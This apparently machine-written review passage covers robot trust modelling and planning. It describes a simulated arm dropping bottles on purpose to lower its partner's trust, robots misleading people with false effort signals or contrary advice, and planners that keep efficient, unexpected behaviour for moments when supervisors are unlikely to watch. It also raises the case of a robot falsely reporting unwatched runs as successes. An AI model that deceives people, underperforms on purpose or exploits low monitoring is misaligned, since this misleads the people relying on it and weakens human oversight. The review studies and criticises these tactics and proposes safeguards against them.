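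The models also assume that the person sees each outcome and judges it as the robot does. If a cook has their back turned when the glass breaks, the arm will lower its estimate of the cook's trust even though that trust has not changed. If the robot misses its own mistake, it may fail to lower its estimate when the person's trust has fallen. OPTIMo's record of failures included only the moments when the drone's software found no edge to follow, so a drone tracking the wrong road would count as performing well. OPTIMo can correct its estimate if the person then takes the controls, but a model that relies on performance alone cannot. None of these models includes what people hear about a robot from one another.

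Lee and Moray's equation, OPTIMo and the Beta model all reduce trust to a single number. Soh and colleagues use a separate value for each task, but every value still concerns what the robot can do. None of these models represents a robot's willingness to take risks, which also affected whether people delegated in Xie's drone game.

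## How should a robot act when it can influence trust?

A robot that can predict how its actions will change someone's trust can also choose actions to change that trust. The table-clearing arm from the first section does this by starting with the plastic bottles, which people let it take, and leaving the wine glass until its partner has watched it succeed several times. In simulation, when the arm was likely to break the glass, the same planning method made it drop bottles on purpose so that its partner would trust it less and take the glass instead. Both tactics can improve the team's results, but dropping bottles on purpose also deceives the partner.

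### From estimated trust to a choice of object

Chen and colleagues call their model the trust-POMDP, because trust is the hidden part of its state. To plan with an estimate of that trust, the arm needs to predict how trust changes and how trust affects the person's actions.

Trust changes after each attempt, depending on how the attempt went:

new trust = a × old trust + b + random variation

The weights a and b differ for every combination of object and outcome, such as a successful move with a bottle, a dropped glass or a can that the person takes. In the fitted model, successes raise trust, failures lower it, and interventions leave it unchanged or slightly lower. The higher a person's trust is, the more a failure lowers it and the less a success raises it.

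Whether the person steps in depends on how likely they think the arm is to succeed with that object, a belief that rises with trust. The belief determines how many points they can expect from leaving the arm alone:

value = belief × points for success + (1 − belief) × points for failure

People don't always pick the better option, so the model turns this value into a probability:

chance of leaving the arm alone = 1 / (1 + e^(−value))

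Stepping in always earns 0 points, so someone who also expects 0 points from leaving the arm alone is equally likely to do either. For the wine glass, someone who is 90% sure of success expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9, or 1.8 points, and leaves the arm alone about 86% of the time. Someone who is 60% sure expects to lose 1.8 points and leaves it alone about 14% of the time. The table repeats the points for each object and adds the formula's predictions.

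| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Arm fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of leaving the arm alone when 90% sure | 71% | 80% | 86% |
| Chance of leaving the arm alone when 60% sure | 65% | 40% | 14% |

A loss of confidence that hardly affects the choice for a bottle reverses the usual choice for the glass. But so few points are at stake with a bottle that, under the formula, even someone certain of success would let the arm take it only 73% of the time. In the experiments, people let the arm take bottles even when their trust was low, so the model probably predicts too many interventions for bottles.

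The planning software combines these rules and looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Suppose the arm never fails, and its partner starts 60% sure about the glass. Reaching for the glass first earns 0.14 × 3, or about 0.4 points on average. If successes with the other objects raise the partner's confidence to 90%, reaching for the glass last earns about 2.6. The early attempts also provide information, because a partner probably trusts the arm more if they let it take the can than if they don't.

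### How well the trust-aware arm did

Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people online. Each person learned the points and rated their trust on Muir's questionnaire. They then watched a video of the arm starting toward an object, chose whether to step in, saw the result and rated their trust again. The arm always succeeded in one round of data collection and usually failed in the other.

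Including trust only slightly improved the model's predictions of when people would step in. Chen and colleagues compared the trust-based model with a version in which people's confidence about each object never changes. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the observed choices, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without, so the choices were about 20 times as probable under the trust-based model. However, that model has two adjustable numbers per object, while the other has one. A common correction deducts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra number, which would cancel almost the entire advantage here.

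The experiments give stronger evidence that planning with trust can help. They compared the trust-aware arm with a "myopic" arm that used the version without trust and took the most valuable objects first: the glass, then the can, then the bottles. Both arms always succeeded, so a partner who never stepped in would score the full 8 points. The trust-aware arm estimated trust without access to anyone's questionnaire answers.

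| | Online, with videos | In person, with a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Difference in team score | Higher with the trust-aware arm (p = 0.006) | Higher with the trust-aware arm (p = 0.004) |
| Effect size implied by the test results | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Fall in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Fall in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |

The reductions are relative to the myopic arm. With ten people in each in-person group, a 71% reduction must mean that seven people took the glass from the myopic arm and two took it from the trust-aware one. That difference is encouraging, but a sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate of the size of the benefit.

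Average trust over the task did not differ clearly between the two groups. The trust-aware arm could still have succeeded by building trust, because the outcome depends on how much people trust the arm when it reaches for the glass. The myopic arm reached for the glass before anyone had seen it succeed. When a partner let it continue, that early success raised trust a lot, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these gains offset the effect of the extra interventions on average trust.

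The comparison does not show whether the arm needed to estimate trust, because a fixed rule of taking the safest objects first would have produced much the same order. The trust-POMDP should do better than that rule when partners differ, because it can take the glass first with someone who already trusts it, but neither experiment tested this.

### Dropping bottles on purpose

By contrast, an arm that usually breaks glasses does better when its partner steps in. Chen and colleagues simulated an arm that fails with the glass 90% of the time. If the partner lets it continue, the average score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points. The arm's best plan was to reach for the glass immediately, before its partner had seen it succeed, when the partner was most likely to take over.

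The researchers then let the simulated arm fail deliberately with any object, and reduced the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The best policy now began with the can, to test how much the partner trusted the arm. If the partner took the can, trust was probably low already, and the arm went on to the glass without deliberate failures. If the partner let it continue, the arm first dropped the bottles on purpose, which lowered trust enough that the partner would probably intervene when it reached for the glass.

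The lower reward makes this tactic much more attractive. Dropping all three bottles gives up 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an intervention at the glass by about 12 percentage points (0.9 divided by 7.8). At the original reward, it would give up 3 points, so the chance would have to rise by about 38 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues simulated this policy and one that maximises trust, with 10,000 runs each. The performance-maximising policy averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximising policy averaged −1.65. The difference is statistically significant, but with so many runs even a tiny difference would be. The test result implies an effect size of about 0.06, so chance affects the score of a single run far more than the choice of policy does.

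The trust-maximising arm illustrates why high trust is a poor goal. It reaches for the glass first, partly because its partner will probably take over and so never see it fail. The partner then watches it handle the other objects and may end up highly trusting an arm that would break nine glasses out of ten.

The simulations involved no people, and real people might not respond as the model predicts. In Salem's experiment, visitors to the house rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but mostly did what it asked anyway. *Designing with Fallibility* (Muravyov and Cila, 2026) mentions another study in which deliberate errors made a robot more likeable. Liking a robot is different from trusting it, but a person who sees an arm drop a bottle may be amused and not worry that it will drop the glass.

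### The objection that this is manipulation

A robot can influence trust by moving the bottles first or by dropping them on purpose, but only the deliberate drop gives its partner false evidence, because it suggests that the arm can't hold a bottle when it can. The partner correctly concludes that they should take the glass, but from a false premise. They may then carry bottles themselves for months because of a weakness the arm doesn't have.

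This looks like successful calibration only because the model has a single trust score. The score falls to a level that suits the glass, but trust in the arm's handling of bottles is now too low. In the experiment described in the previous section, Soh and colleagues found that people's trust differs from task to task, so a robot that lowers trust for every task will usually create new errors while correcting others.

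The tactic also works only while people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Suppose a partner thinks the arm is equally likely to be clumsy or capable, and that clumsy arms drop half their bottles while capable ones drop 2%. One drop raises the partner's probability that the arm is clumsy from 50% to 96%. If the partner learns that capable arms drop 40% of bottles as a ruse, the same drop raises it only to 56%. Drops, whether deliberate or genuine, are then much less useful as warnings.

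The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. A robot can mislead people about the outside world, pretend to have a capacity or feeling it lacks, or hide a capacity it has. A deliberate drop is deception of the third kind. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) treats hiding a capacity as a particular problem because it betrays what people expect of the robot and withholds information they need in order to consent.

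Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people to judge one of three stories on a scale from −100 (disapprove) to +100 (approve):

| Kind of deception | Story | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| About the world | A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon | +22.7 |
| Pretending to a feeling | A robot shop worker says it will be sore from carrying a couch, so a colleague tells it to stop and finds someone else | −39.3 |
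| Hiding a capacity | A cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a holiday rental | −74.6 |

People may condemn a dropped bottle less strongly than the secret filming in the last result, because the filming also invades the guest's privacy. The couch story is closer to the table-clearing case, since the robot feigns a weakness and people take over its work. However, the arm would drop the bottle to save a glass, and people who justified the care robot's lie mostly cited the harm or pain it prevented. The strongest reason to judge the arm more harshly than the care robot is that the woman with Alzheimer's could do little with the truth, while the arm's partner needs the truth to decide what to pick up.

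Experiments in which robots deceived the participants themselves also give reason for caution. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,663 participants, in *Deception in HRI and its Implications* and found that deception often lowered trust. In one, a robot moved slowly at first and then suddenly much faster, and people felt it had outwitted them. In others, robots that disguised where they were heading lost trust even though people found them entertaining. But when a robot lied about who won rounds of a game to even out the wins, players who learned of the lie were no less willing to play again. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect.

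*Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* (2026), the page for a workshop at the IEEE RO-MAN robotics conference in August 2026, argues that white lies and deliberate errors can foster trust and improve therapy or teaching, though it acknowledges that such deception is controversial. Chen and colleagues' robot arm would instead use errors to lower trust. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, is concerned that deception by robots could, over the longer term, weaken the trust that people need to cooperate with one another. An hour-long experiment could not detect such a change.

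### When the robot has its own goals

The table-clearing arm is at least rewarded for results that its partner also wants. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies what happens when a robot and a person want partly different things and the person doesn't know the robot's goals. In its model, a trusting person takes the robot's actions at face value and assumes that none of them are meant to influence anyone. This is a narrower meaning of "trust" than an attitude about success.

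For example, a robot and a person might set a table over two turns. Each can bring up to two plates per turn, but they can't both carry plates at once. Each earns a point for every plate on the table at the end, whoever brought it, and loses points for their own effort. Carrying n plates takes 0.2n² points from the robot's score or 0.25n² from the person's.

| | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's score | Person's score |
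|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's costs | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot misleads a trusting person | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot brings only one plate, so the person concludes that carrying plates is hard for it and fetches the next two. The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. Although nobody programmed the robot to deceive, it misleads the person because doing so maximises its own score when its partner takes its actions at face value.

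A person who knows that the robot may be trying to influence them is better protected than a trusting person only if they already have a good idea of how much effort a task takes the robot. Someone who was fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot would not change their mind if it brought only one plate, so the robot would bring all four. But if they initially considered a wide range of effort levels equally likely, the robot could mislead them as easily as the trusting person.

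The same planning method can also help both sides. In another simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table toward a goal. The robot first pulled it the wrong way, which convinced the person to do more of the pushing, and both ended up better off than if the robot had simply pushed. The simulated person had at first greatly underestimated how much of a burden effort was for the robot, so the pull moved their estimate in the right direction. In the plate example, the robot's action moved the person's estimate away from the truth and left the person worse off.

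Losey and Sadigh then tested a simple version of the tactic on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to help balance a simulated pole on a cart. One robot always helped keep the pole upright. The other pushed it off balance at the start so that people would take over. This could be useful in rehabilitation, where too much help from a robot can stop patients from doing the work themselves. People put in significantly more effort with the robot that unbalanced the pole, but the pole stayed upright for less time.

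That robot also misled people about its goal. Both robots were trying to keep the pole upright, but agreement that the robot was doing so fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Yet people felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05). A robot that relied on its partner to notice the deception and object would probably have received no objection.

### Bad advice for someone who will do the opposite

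*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) shows that a robot's assumptions about distrustful people can cause it to mislead them even when both want the same outcome. In the paper's simulation, a robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on protective gear before entering each one. Putting on the gear takes time, but entering without it is dangerous if there is a threat. The robot predicts the person's trust with Guo and Yang's Beta model from the previous section.

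The researchers compared two assumptions about what people do when they don't follow the robot's advice. Under "disuse", they ignore the advice and use their own judgement. Under "reverse psychology", they do the opposite of what the robot says. In that case, someone with trust of 0.2 follows the advice 20% of the time and does the opposite 80% of the time. A robot that wants this person to wear the gear should therefore tell them not to, because they will then wear it 80% of the time instead of 20%.

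Each time the robot's bad advice turns out wrong, the person trusts it less and more reliably does the opposite of what it advises. Very low trust is about as useful to this robot as very high trust. In the model, failures change trust faster than successes, so the robot will push even someone whose trust is slightly above the midpoint into distrust, because that makes them predictable sooner.

This helps only if the person really is contrary. The table shows average team scores for an accurate robot whose partner starts with trust of 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

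| | Contrary person | Person who ignores the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects a contrary person and misleads them | −768 | −809 |
| Robot expects to be ignored and advises honestly | −878 | −711 |

If the robot can't tell which kind of person it is working with, misleading them gives a better average score only when more than about 47% of distrustful people are contrary. Guo and colleagues took the idea of reverse psychology from research on how people treat one another and did not test whether anyone behaves this way toward a robot. Misleading advice left average trust at 0.22 at the end of the mission, compared with 0.48 after honest advice. This lower trust would matter on the next mission, which the robot's score does not include.

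### Keeping the influence honest

A robot can hardly avoid influencing trust, because people learn from whatever it does. But designers can limit how it influences trust by choosing the signals it gives, the actions it may take and the rewards it plans for.

The glass-breaking arm could give its partner honest evidence by first trying to lift an unbreakable plastic goblet. If it can't grip stemware, it would probably fail without pretending to, and nothing would break. Because trust carries over mainly between similar tasks, this failure should make the partner doubt the arm's grip on glasses more than its grip on bottles. A spoken warning would be simpler, but Chen and colleagues' arm couldn't talk.

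However, a robot's speech could mislead people about how much to trust it. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022), 227 people watched videos of a humanoid robot that either worked properly or seemed faulty. Faults lowered trust much less when the robot spoke than when it was silent. If a voice makes people forgive faults without telling them anything about the cause, they could end up trusting the robot too much.

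Designers can also decide which actions the planning software may consider. In Chen and colleagues' results, the arm failed deliberately only after they added that option to the list. Without it, the arm reached for the glass early. The simulated arm also had to try to pick up every object. If it could have left the glass for its partner, it would have avoided the likely loss of 7.8 points without lowering anyone's trust. A workable rule would let a robot choose the order of its tasks, demonstrate what it can do and decline a job, but forbid it from performing worse than it can in order to change someone's opinion of it.

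Such a rule needs an exception for activities that depend on the robot holding back, such as rehabilitation or play. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, a 2025 study, describes a robot that pretends to hand over a cone and pulls it away, as some street vendors do. The trick is obviously a performance, and the person always gets the cone in the end. A rehabilitation robot can't rely on patients to recognise a trick, but it could tell them beforehand that it will sometimes help less so that they do more themselves.

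Guo and colleagues changed the robot's reward by adding a bonus whenever its advice turned out to be right, since correct advice raises trust. This removed most of the misleading advice, but it sometimes lowered the team's score. When trust started at 0.67, the score barely fell, even with a contrary person (−801 with the bonus, compared with −798 without it). When trust started at 0.33, the score with a contrary person fell from −768 to −833, while final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35. The bonus also shrinks over the mission, from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the last, where the robot goes back to misleading people who distrust it.

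The bonus rewards gains in trust, so it can't correct trust that is already too high. A designer could instead penalise the gap between a person's trust in each task and the robot's actual success rate, but even this penalty can favour deception. Suppose a partner expects the arm to succeed with 95% of bottles and 80% of glasses, when the actual rates are 100% and 10%. After the arm deliberately drops some bottles, the partner expects 50% and 40%. If the penalty is the sum of the squared gaps for the two kinds of object, it falls from 0.49 to 0.34, so the arm gains by dropping bottles. If the penalty counts each of the three bottles separately, it rises from 0.50 to 0.84 and discourages the drops.

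A small change in how designers count errors can therefore determine whether the robot deceives anyone. This is a good reason to rule out deliberate failures directly and use the penalty only to choose among honest actions.

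## When should a robot do what people expect instead of what is most efficient?

A robot can lose someone's trust by doing a job well in a way they didn't expect. In one task from *Trust-Aware Planning*, a robot has to take coffee from one room to another. On its supervisor's map, the best route takes 13 units of effort, and the supervisor expects the robot to use that route. The robot's map shows rubble there, which raises the effort to 500, so a detour that takes 19 is far better. A supervisor who doesn't know about the rubble sees the robot leave the expected route for no apparent reason and may stop it.

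The robot could follow the expected route, take the detour and risk the person intervening, or explain the detour, which changes the person's expectations instead of the plan. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats explanation as a complement to expected behaviour, which shouldn't need explaining.

### How far a plan is from the expected one

An explicable plan is one that matches what the person expects the robot to do. To find one, the robot needs the person's model of it and of its surroundings. The expected plan is the best plan in that model, and the robot scores its own plan against it:

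explicability = −(distance between the robot's plan and the expected plan)

A score of 0 means the plan is exactly what the person expected. If the person would accept several plans, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses the distance to the nearest one. A common measure of distance is the difference in cost between the robot's plan and the expected plan, both calculated using the person's model. On the supervisor's map, the detour has a cost of 19 and the expected route has a cost of 13, so the detour scores −6. A route that runs through a wall on that map would score minus infinity, because the person thinks it can't work.

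The rubble doesn't affect the score because the supervisor doesn't know about it. A robot following the rule in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) would choose the lowest-cost plan among the most explicable ones, so it would incur a cost of 500 to avoid a score of −6.

A plan's extra cost is only a rough guide to how surprising it is. In *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), people instead mark each action in a plan as expected or not. The plan's score is the share of expected actions, so eight out of ten gives 0.8. Software then learns to predict these scores from the differences between plans. Both methods depend on the robot having an accurate model of the person. In simulated trials in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), a robot that misjudged its partner's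 appetite for risk acted in ways that were more surprising to its partner.

### Fitting a known goal, or revealing an unknown one

The same problem arises within a single movement of a robot's arm. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion, which people often treat as the same thing. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. Predictable motion, like an explicable plan, matches what people expect, but legible motion may have to depart from it.

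Imagine two cups 20 cm apart, each about 41 cm from the robot's hand. If the robot is going for the right-hand cup, a direct reach is the most predictable, but it starts out much like a reach for the other cup. Swinging out to the right makes the goal clearer. The model that Dragan and colleagues use assumes that people expect efficient motion, so an observer compares how long the whole path would be for each cup, given the movement so far. For cups at equal distances, a simple version is:

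probability of a cup is proportional to e^(−(path so far + shortest remaining path) / 2)

Lengths are in centimetres, and the 2 is an example value for how strongly the observer expects efficiency. The table shows the result after the hand has moved forward 10 cm.

| | Direct reach | Reach that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| Total path if the goal is the right-hand cup | 41.2 cm | 42.9 cm |
| Total path if the goal is the left-hand cup | 42.8 cm | 47.8 cm |
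| Observer's probability for the right-hand cup | 69% | 92% |

The swing adds less than 2 cm and removes most of the doubt. A full legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement, with more weight on the beginning because any reach reveals its goal by the end.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tested the distinction between legible and predictable motion with 432 people recruited online. They watched a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects. On a score that rewarded guessing the target early and correctly, legible motion averaged 6.75 and predictable motion 5.73. Predictable motion matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small, and the difference in expectations did not hold for HERB. Five more people were asked how they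 expected HERB to reach, and each gave a different answer. One expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the second object for support.

A robot therefore can't assume that the path it calculates as efficient is the one its partner expects. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle et al., 2026) proposes learning expectations from motions that people demonstrate, then giving less weight to motions that people interrupt. This could work while people are watching, but someone who has stopped watching won't interrupt a surprising motion.

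In a second experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, a more exaggerated swing helped people identify the goal only up to a point. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the first half of the most exaggerated reach were less confident about the goal than those who saw the first half of a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

### Legible motion in a shared task

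Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested these motions on a real robot. Eighteen people each prepared tea orders with it. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients. The robot used legible motion, predictable motion or "functional" motion, which avoids collisions but may twist and turn.

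When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. They did not finish the order significantly sooner, partly because some looked back at the robot to check their guess. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage, since a direct reach was clear enough. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier learning-based method for ignoring such differences between scenes.

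Twelve of the 18 people preferred the legible robot, but the participants did not report trusting it significantly more than the predictable one. They trusted the functional robot least. However, the researchers deliberately picked its least legible paths, so ordinary functional motion may reduce trust less.

People also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the predictable motion, although it was less direct. In an online follow-up where nobody had to guess the goal, people chose the predictable motion as the better match to their expectations about 70% of the time. Asking people after a task whether a robot moved as they expected may therefore measure how easy the robot was to work with.

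These results suggest using legible motion when a partner has to act on a goal they don't know and several goals are plausible. Predictable motion suits a partner who knows the goal, especially one close enough that a sudden arm swing could startle them.

### A planner that saves surprises for when trust is high

Matching expectations takes extra effort, and a surprising plan causes trouble only if someone sees it. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma, Sreedharan and Kambhampati) presents a planner that uses both facts. The planner is a Markov decision process whose state is the supervisor's level of trust, which the robot can find out by asking. Each level has its own task, and for each task the robot chooses the expected plan, the most efficient plan or a compromise. The supervisor may monitor the task or do something else, and is less likely to monitor when trust is high.

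A perfectly explicable plan always raises trust by one level, unless it is already at the top. For any other plan, there are three possibilities, where m is the chance that the supervisor monitors and s is a number from 0 to 1 that increases with the plan's explicability:

- trust rises one level with probability 1 − m
- trust stays the same with probability m × s
- trust falls one level with probability m × (1 − s).

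Trust can rise when nobody monitors the robot, because the supervisor then learns only that it finished the job. Suppose trust is 0.26 and the chance of monitoring is 0.74. If the robot chooses an efficient but wholly unexpected plan, s is 0, so trust rises with probability 0.26 and falls with probability 0.74. With a compromise plan where s is 0.5, trust still rises with probability 0.26, but it stays the same with probability 0.37 and falls with probability 0.37.

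The planner also counts the cost of an intervention:

average cost = (1 − m) × cost of the plan + m × cost when monitored

When the supervisor is monitoring the robot, the cost of a surprising plan is the effort spent before the supervisor stops the robot, plus a penalty for not finishing. In another coffee task, the expected plan has a cost of 12 and the efficient plan has a cost of 6. The table assumes a cost of 20 for being stopped and the same task at every trust level. The trust levels and monitoring rates come from the researchers' rover demonstration.

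| Trust | Chance of monitoring | Cost of expected plan | Average cost of efficient plan | Effect of efficient plan on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12 | 20.0 | Stays at 0 |
| 0.26 | 74% | 12 | 16.4 | Rises 26%, falls 74% |
| 0.51 | 49% | 12 | 12.9 | Rises 51%, falls 49% |
| 0.76 | 24% | 12 | 9.4 | Stays 76%, falls 24% |

The efficient plan is better only at the highest level of trust. A robot that uses it at that level, and otherwise does what people expect, would average about 9.9 per task in the long run instead of 12, where lower is better. Trust keeps changing, though, because the supervisor still catches about one efficient plan in four, and the robot then spends the next task regaining the lost level.

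The researchers first applied the planner to a simulated Mars rover supervised by an astronaut. The astronaut wrongly believes that the rover must empty its store before picking up another sample. The plan the astronaut expects for collecting metal from two places therefore includes a needless unloading and takes seven steps, while the efficient plan takes six. The planner again chose expected plans at the three lower trust levels and the efficient plan at the highest. When trust started at the lowest level, the planner's expected value was −179.34, compared with −415.89 for a rover that always did what the astronaut expected. This 57% improvement depends on the planner's assumptions about how trust changes, because no real person took part.

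### Ten rounds with real supervisors

The researchers then recruited 79 students to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, a student could either monitor the robot and choose whether to stop it, or label images for an extra 100 points. Students gained 100 points if the robot succeeded, lost 200 if it failed, and gained 50 for stopping a bad plan. With this scoring, labelling images earns more points on average whenever the robot has more than a 60% chance of success.

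Students saw a map that differed from the robot's, and the researchers told them to expect the shortest route. After each round, the students answered Muir's trust questions, and their score determined the robot's next task. The trust-aware robot followed the plans students expected at the two lower trust levels and efficient plans at the two upper ones. Most settings of the planner had produced this policy. The robots in the other three groups did not take trust into account.

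| Robot's plans | People recruited | People analysed, as implied by the statistics | Average trust in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always expected | 18 | 10 | Higher than trust-aware, but shown only on a graph |
| Trust-aware | 24 | 18 | 0.74 |
| Random mix | 20 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Always efficient | 17 | 13 | 0.39 |

Trust was significantly higher with the trust-aware robot than with the random or always-efficient one. The researchers suggest that the trust-aware and always-expected robots build trust about equally well, because they found no significant difference in how trust grew with the two. But that comparison included only 28 people, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Trust rose nearly twice as much from the first round to the last with the always-expected robot (effect size 1.59) as with the trust-aware one (0.84).

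The analysis left out anyone who had monitored the robot in three rounds or fewer, on the grounds that they had seen too little of it. But people who trust a robot have less reason to monitor it, so this rule may have removed some of the most trusting participants. It seems to have removed eight of the 18 people whose robot always did what people expected.

The robot's effort and the minutes people spent monitoring it also came to a much lower combined total for the trust-aware robot, averaging 156 units against 3,170 for the always-expected robot. Nearly all of this gap must come from the task with the rubble, which the robot received only at the highest trust level. Following the expected route in six rounds of that task would add 3,000 units. On the other three tasks, the efficient plan saves only 2, 6 or 9 units, so a more ordinary set of tasks would produce a much smaller benefit.

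The printed cost figures are inconsistent. The standard deviation for the always-expected robot is 4,045, which is larger than the mean and larger than is possible if the total cost of ten rounds is at most about 5,030. It would also give a t-value, which compares a difference with its uncertainty, near 3, but the researchers report 9.63. They may have printed the square root of the summed squared deviations without first dividing by the sample size, which would fit the figures exactly and make the true standard deviation about 1,350. The saving is statistically significant either way, but the printed standard deviation is unreliable.

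The experiment also tested the assumption that trust determines monitoring. Among people who did not have the trust-aware robot, the estimated monitoring rate fell from 72% at the lowest trust level to 64%, 52% and then 23% at the highest. The planner chose the same policy when given these rates. However, trust only weakly predicts whether someone will monitor the robot on a given occasion. *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction* (Zahedi, 2023) reports a correlation of −0.21 between trust and monitoring, which means that trust accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether someone monitored. A robot that assumes a trusting supervisor isn't monitoring it will therefore often be wrong.

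### What if the robot's map is wrong?

Like the mental-model framework of trust, the planner assumes that the robot's own model of the task is correct. In the rover demonstration and the experiment, any disagreement was due to the person's ignorance, so less monitoring did no harm. In a real building, the supervisor may know that the floor on the detour is wet. The unexpected route would then be a sign that the robot has made a mistake, but the planner saves unexpected routes for when the supervisor is least likely to be watching.

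Suppose the robot keeps taking a bad detour. If the supervisor has a 74% chance of monitoring each run, they will probably see the problem the first time. If the chance is 24%, the robot will make about three bad runs on average before the supervisor sees one. If the robot wrongly reports that those unwatched runs succeeded, the supervisor's trust will stay high and monitoring will stay low. That trust is also poor evidence that the detour is good, because the robot earned much of it by following expected routes.

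Ten rounds are too few to show how this develops over months. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a robot's hardware may wear out while people grow more confident in it because nothing has gone wrong. In their view, the most important case is a person who overtrusts a robot after many routine handovers, and single-session studies can't detect this.

Zahedi, Verma, Sreedharan and Kambhampati recognise the problem and suggest that the robot allow for a small chance that its model is wrong and that it will fail when nobody is watching. Designers would attach a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust to such failures, so that the robot no longer aims for complete trust. They compare this to the off-switch game, a model in which a robot has a reason to let people switch it off because it is unsure what they want.

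The remedy works only if the robot's estimate of its own error rate is about right. In the coffee example, suppose an unwatched failure carries a penalty of 500 units and the expected plan is safe. At the highest trust level, the efficient plan is then worthwhile only if its chance of failure is below about 0.7%. A robot that estimates the chance at 0.1% will choose the efficient plan. If the true chance is 5%, unwatched failures will add an average penalty of 19 units per task, while the plan saves fewer than 3.

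The planner also cannot directly ask for more monitoring. To get it, the robot must lower the supervisor's trust by doing something unexpected while the supervisor is watching, which is inefficient. Designers could add a request to the planner's list of actions, so that the robot asks the supervisor to watch the first time it takes a new route.

Another option is to set a minimum amount of monitoring that the robot can't reduce by earning trust. Zahedi calculated such a minimum for a delivery robot that might take a risky shortcut if its supervisor watched too little. Watching 10 of the safe route's 29 steps was enough to keep the robot on it. People who were given this figure stayed close to it, while those who had to find their own strategy did not. In the coffee example, the efficient plan remains better than the expected one as long as the chance of monitoring is below 43%, so the robot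 can still benefit from the efficient plan under regular spot checks.

Pagliarani and colleagues would base the choice on uncertainty instead of trust. In their example, a robot handing a cup to a hospital patient prioritises predictable motion when it is unsure how people nearby will move, and speed when it is more certain and has enough room. They haven't tested this rule, and it too depends on the robot recognising when it is uncertain. But it doesn't reward the robot for being unwatched. The coffee robot could apply the same idea to its map, taking the detour if it has recently checked the route and asking the supervisor if it hasn't. Defaulting to the expected route would not always be safer, since that route may lead through rubble the supervisor doesn't know about.

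## Do explanations bring trust to the right level?

The coffee robot from the previous section can take its detour without alarming its supervisor if it explains why. But a robot can also give a convincing reason for a bad decision, so people may accept its explanation and rely on it when they shouldn't.

A robot can tell its teammates why it chose an action, how confident it is in that action, and where it is likely to fail. Giving the reason should change a teammate's trust when their doubt comes from a missing fact, such as rubble on the usual route. Sharing its confidence and known weaknesses should mainly help teammates calibrate their trust, raising it for some actions and lowering it for others, so average trust may not change.

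Suppose the table-clearing arm succeeds with 95% of wine glasses in good light but only 50% in glare. A third of the glasses stand in glare, so it succeeds with 80% overall. A partner who knows only that average lets the arm take every glass and gains an average of 0.6 points per glass under the first section's scoring. If the arm warns its partner about glare, the partner can take the glasses in glare, and the average gain rises to 1.6 points. The partner still expects the arm to succeed with 80% of glasses overall, so a general trust questionnaire wouldn't show the improvement. If the arm explained only that it chose a glass because that glass was nearest, the partner would be no better at deciding when to step in.

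### Correcting the person's map

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a correction to the person's model. The robot looks for the smallest set of changes that makes its plan the best one in that model:

cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model = cost of the cheapest plan in the corrected model

Every change must agree with the robot's own model, so the robot can't invent an obstacle to justify itself.

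Suppose the coffee robot's supervisor also has a back corridor on their map. That route takes 16 units of effort, compared with 13 for the usual corridor and 19 for the detour. The robot has found rubble in both corridors. It also knows about a jammed lift and a locked storeroom, which don't affect the delivery.

| What the robot tells the supervisor | Cheapest route on the corrected map | Does the detour look best? |
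|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Usual corridor, 13 | No |
| Rubble blocks the usual corridor | Back corridor, 16 | No |
| Rubble blocks both corridors | Detour, 19 | Yes |
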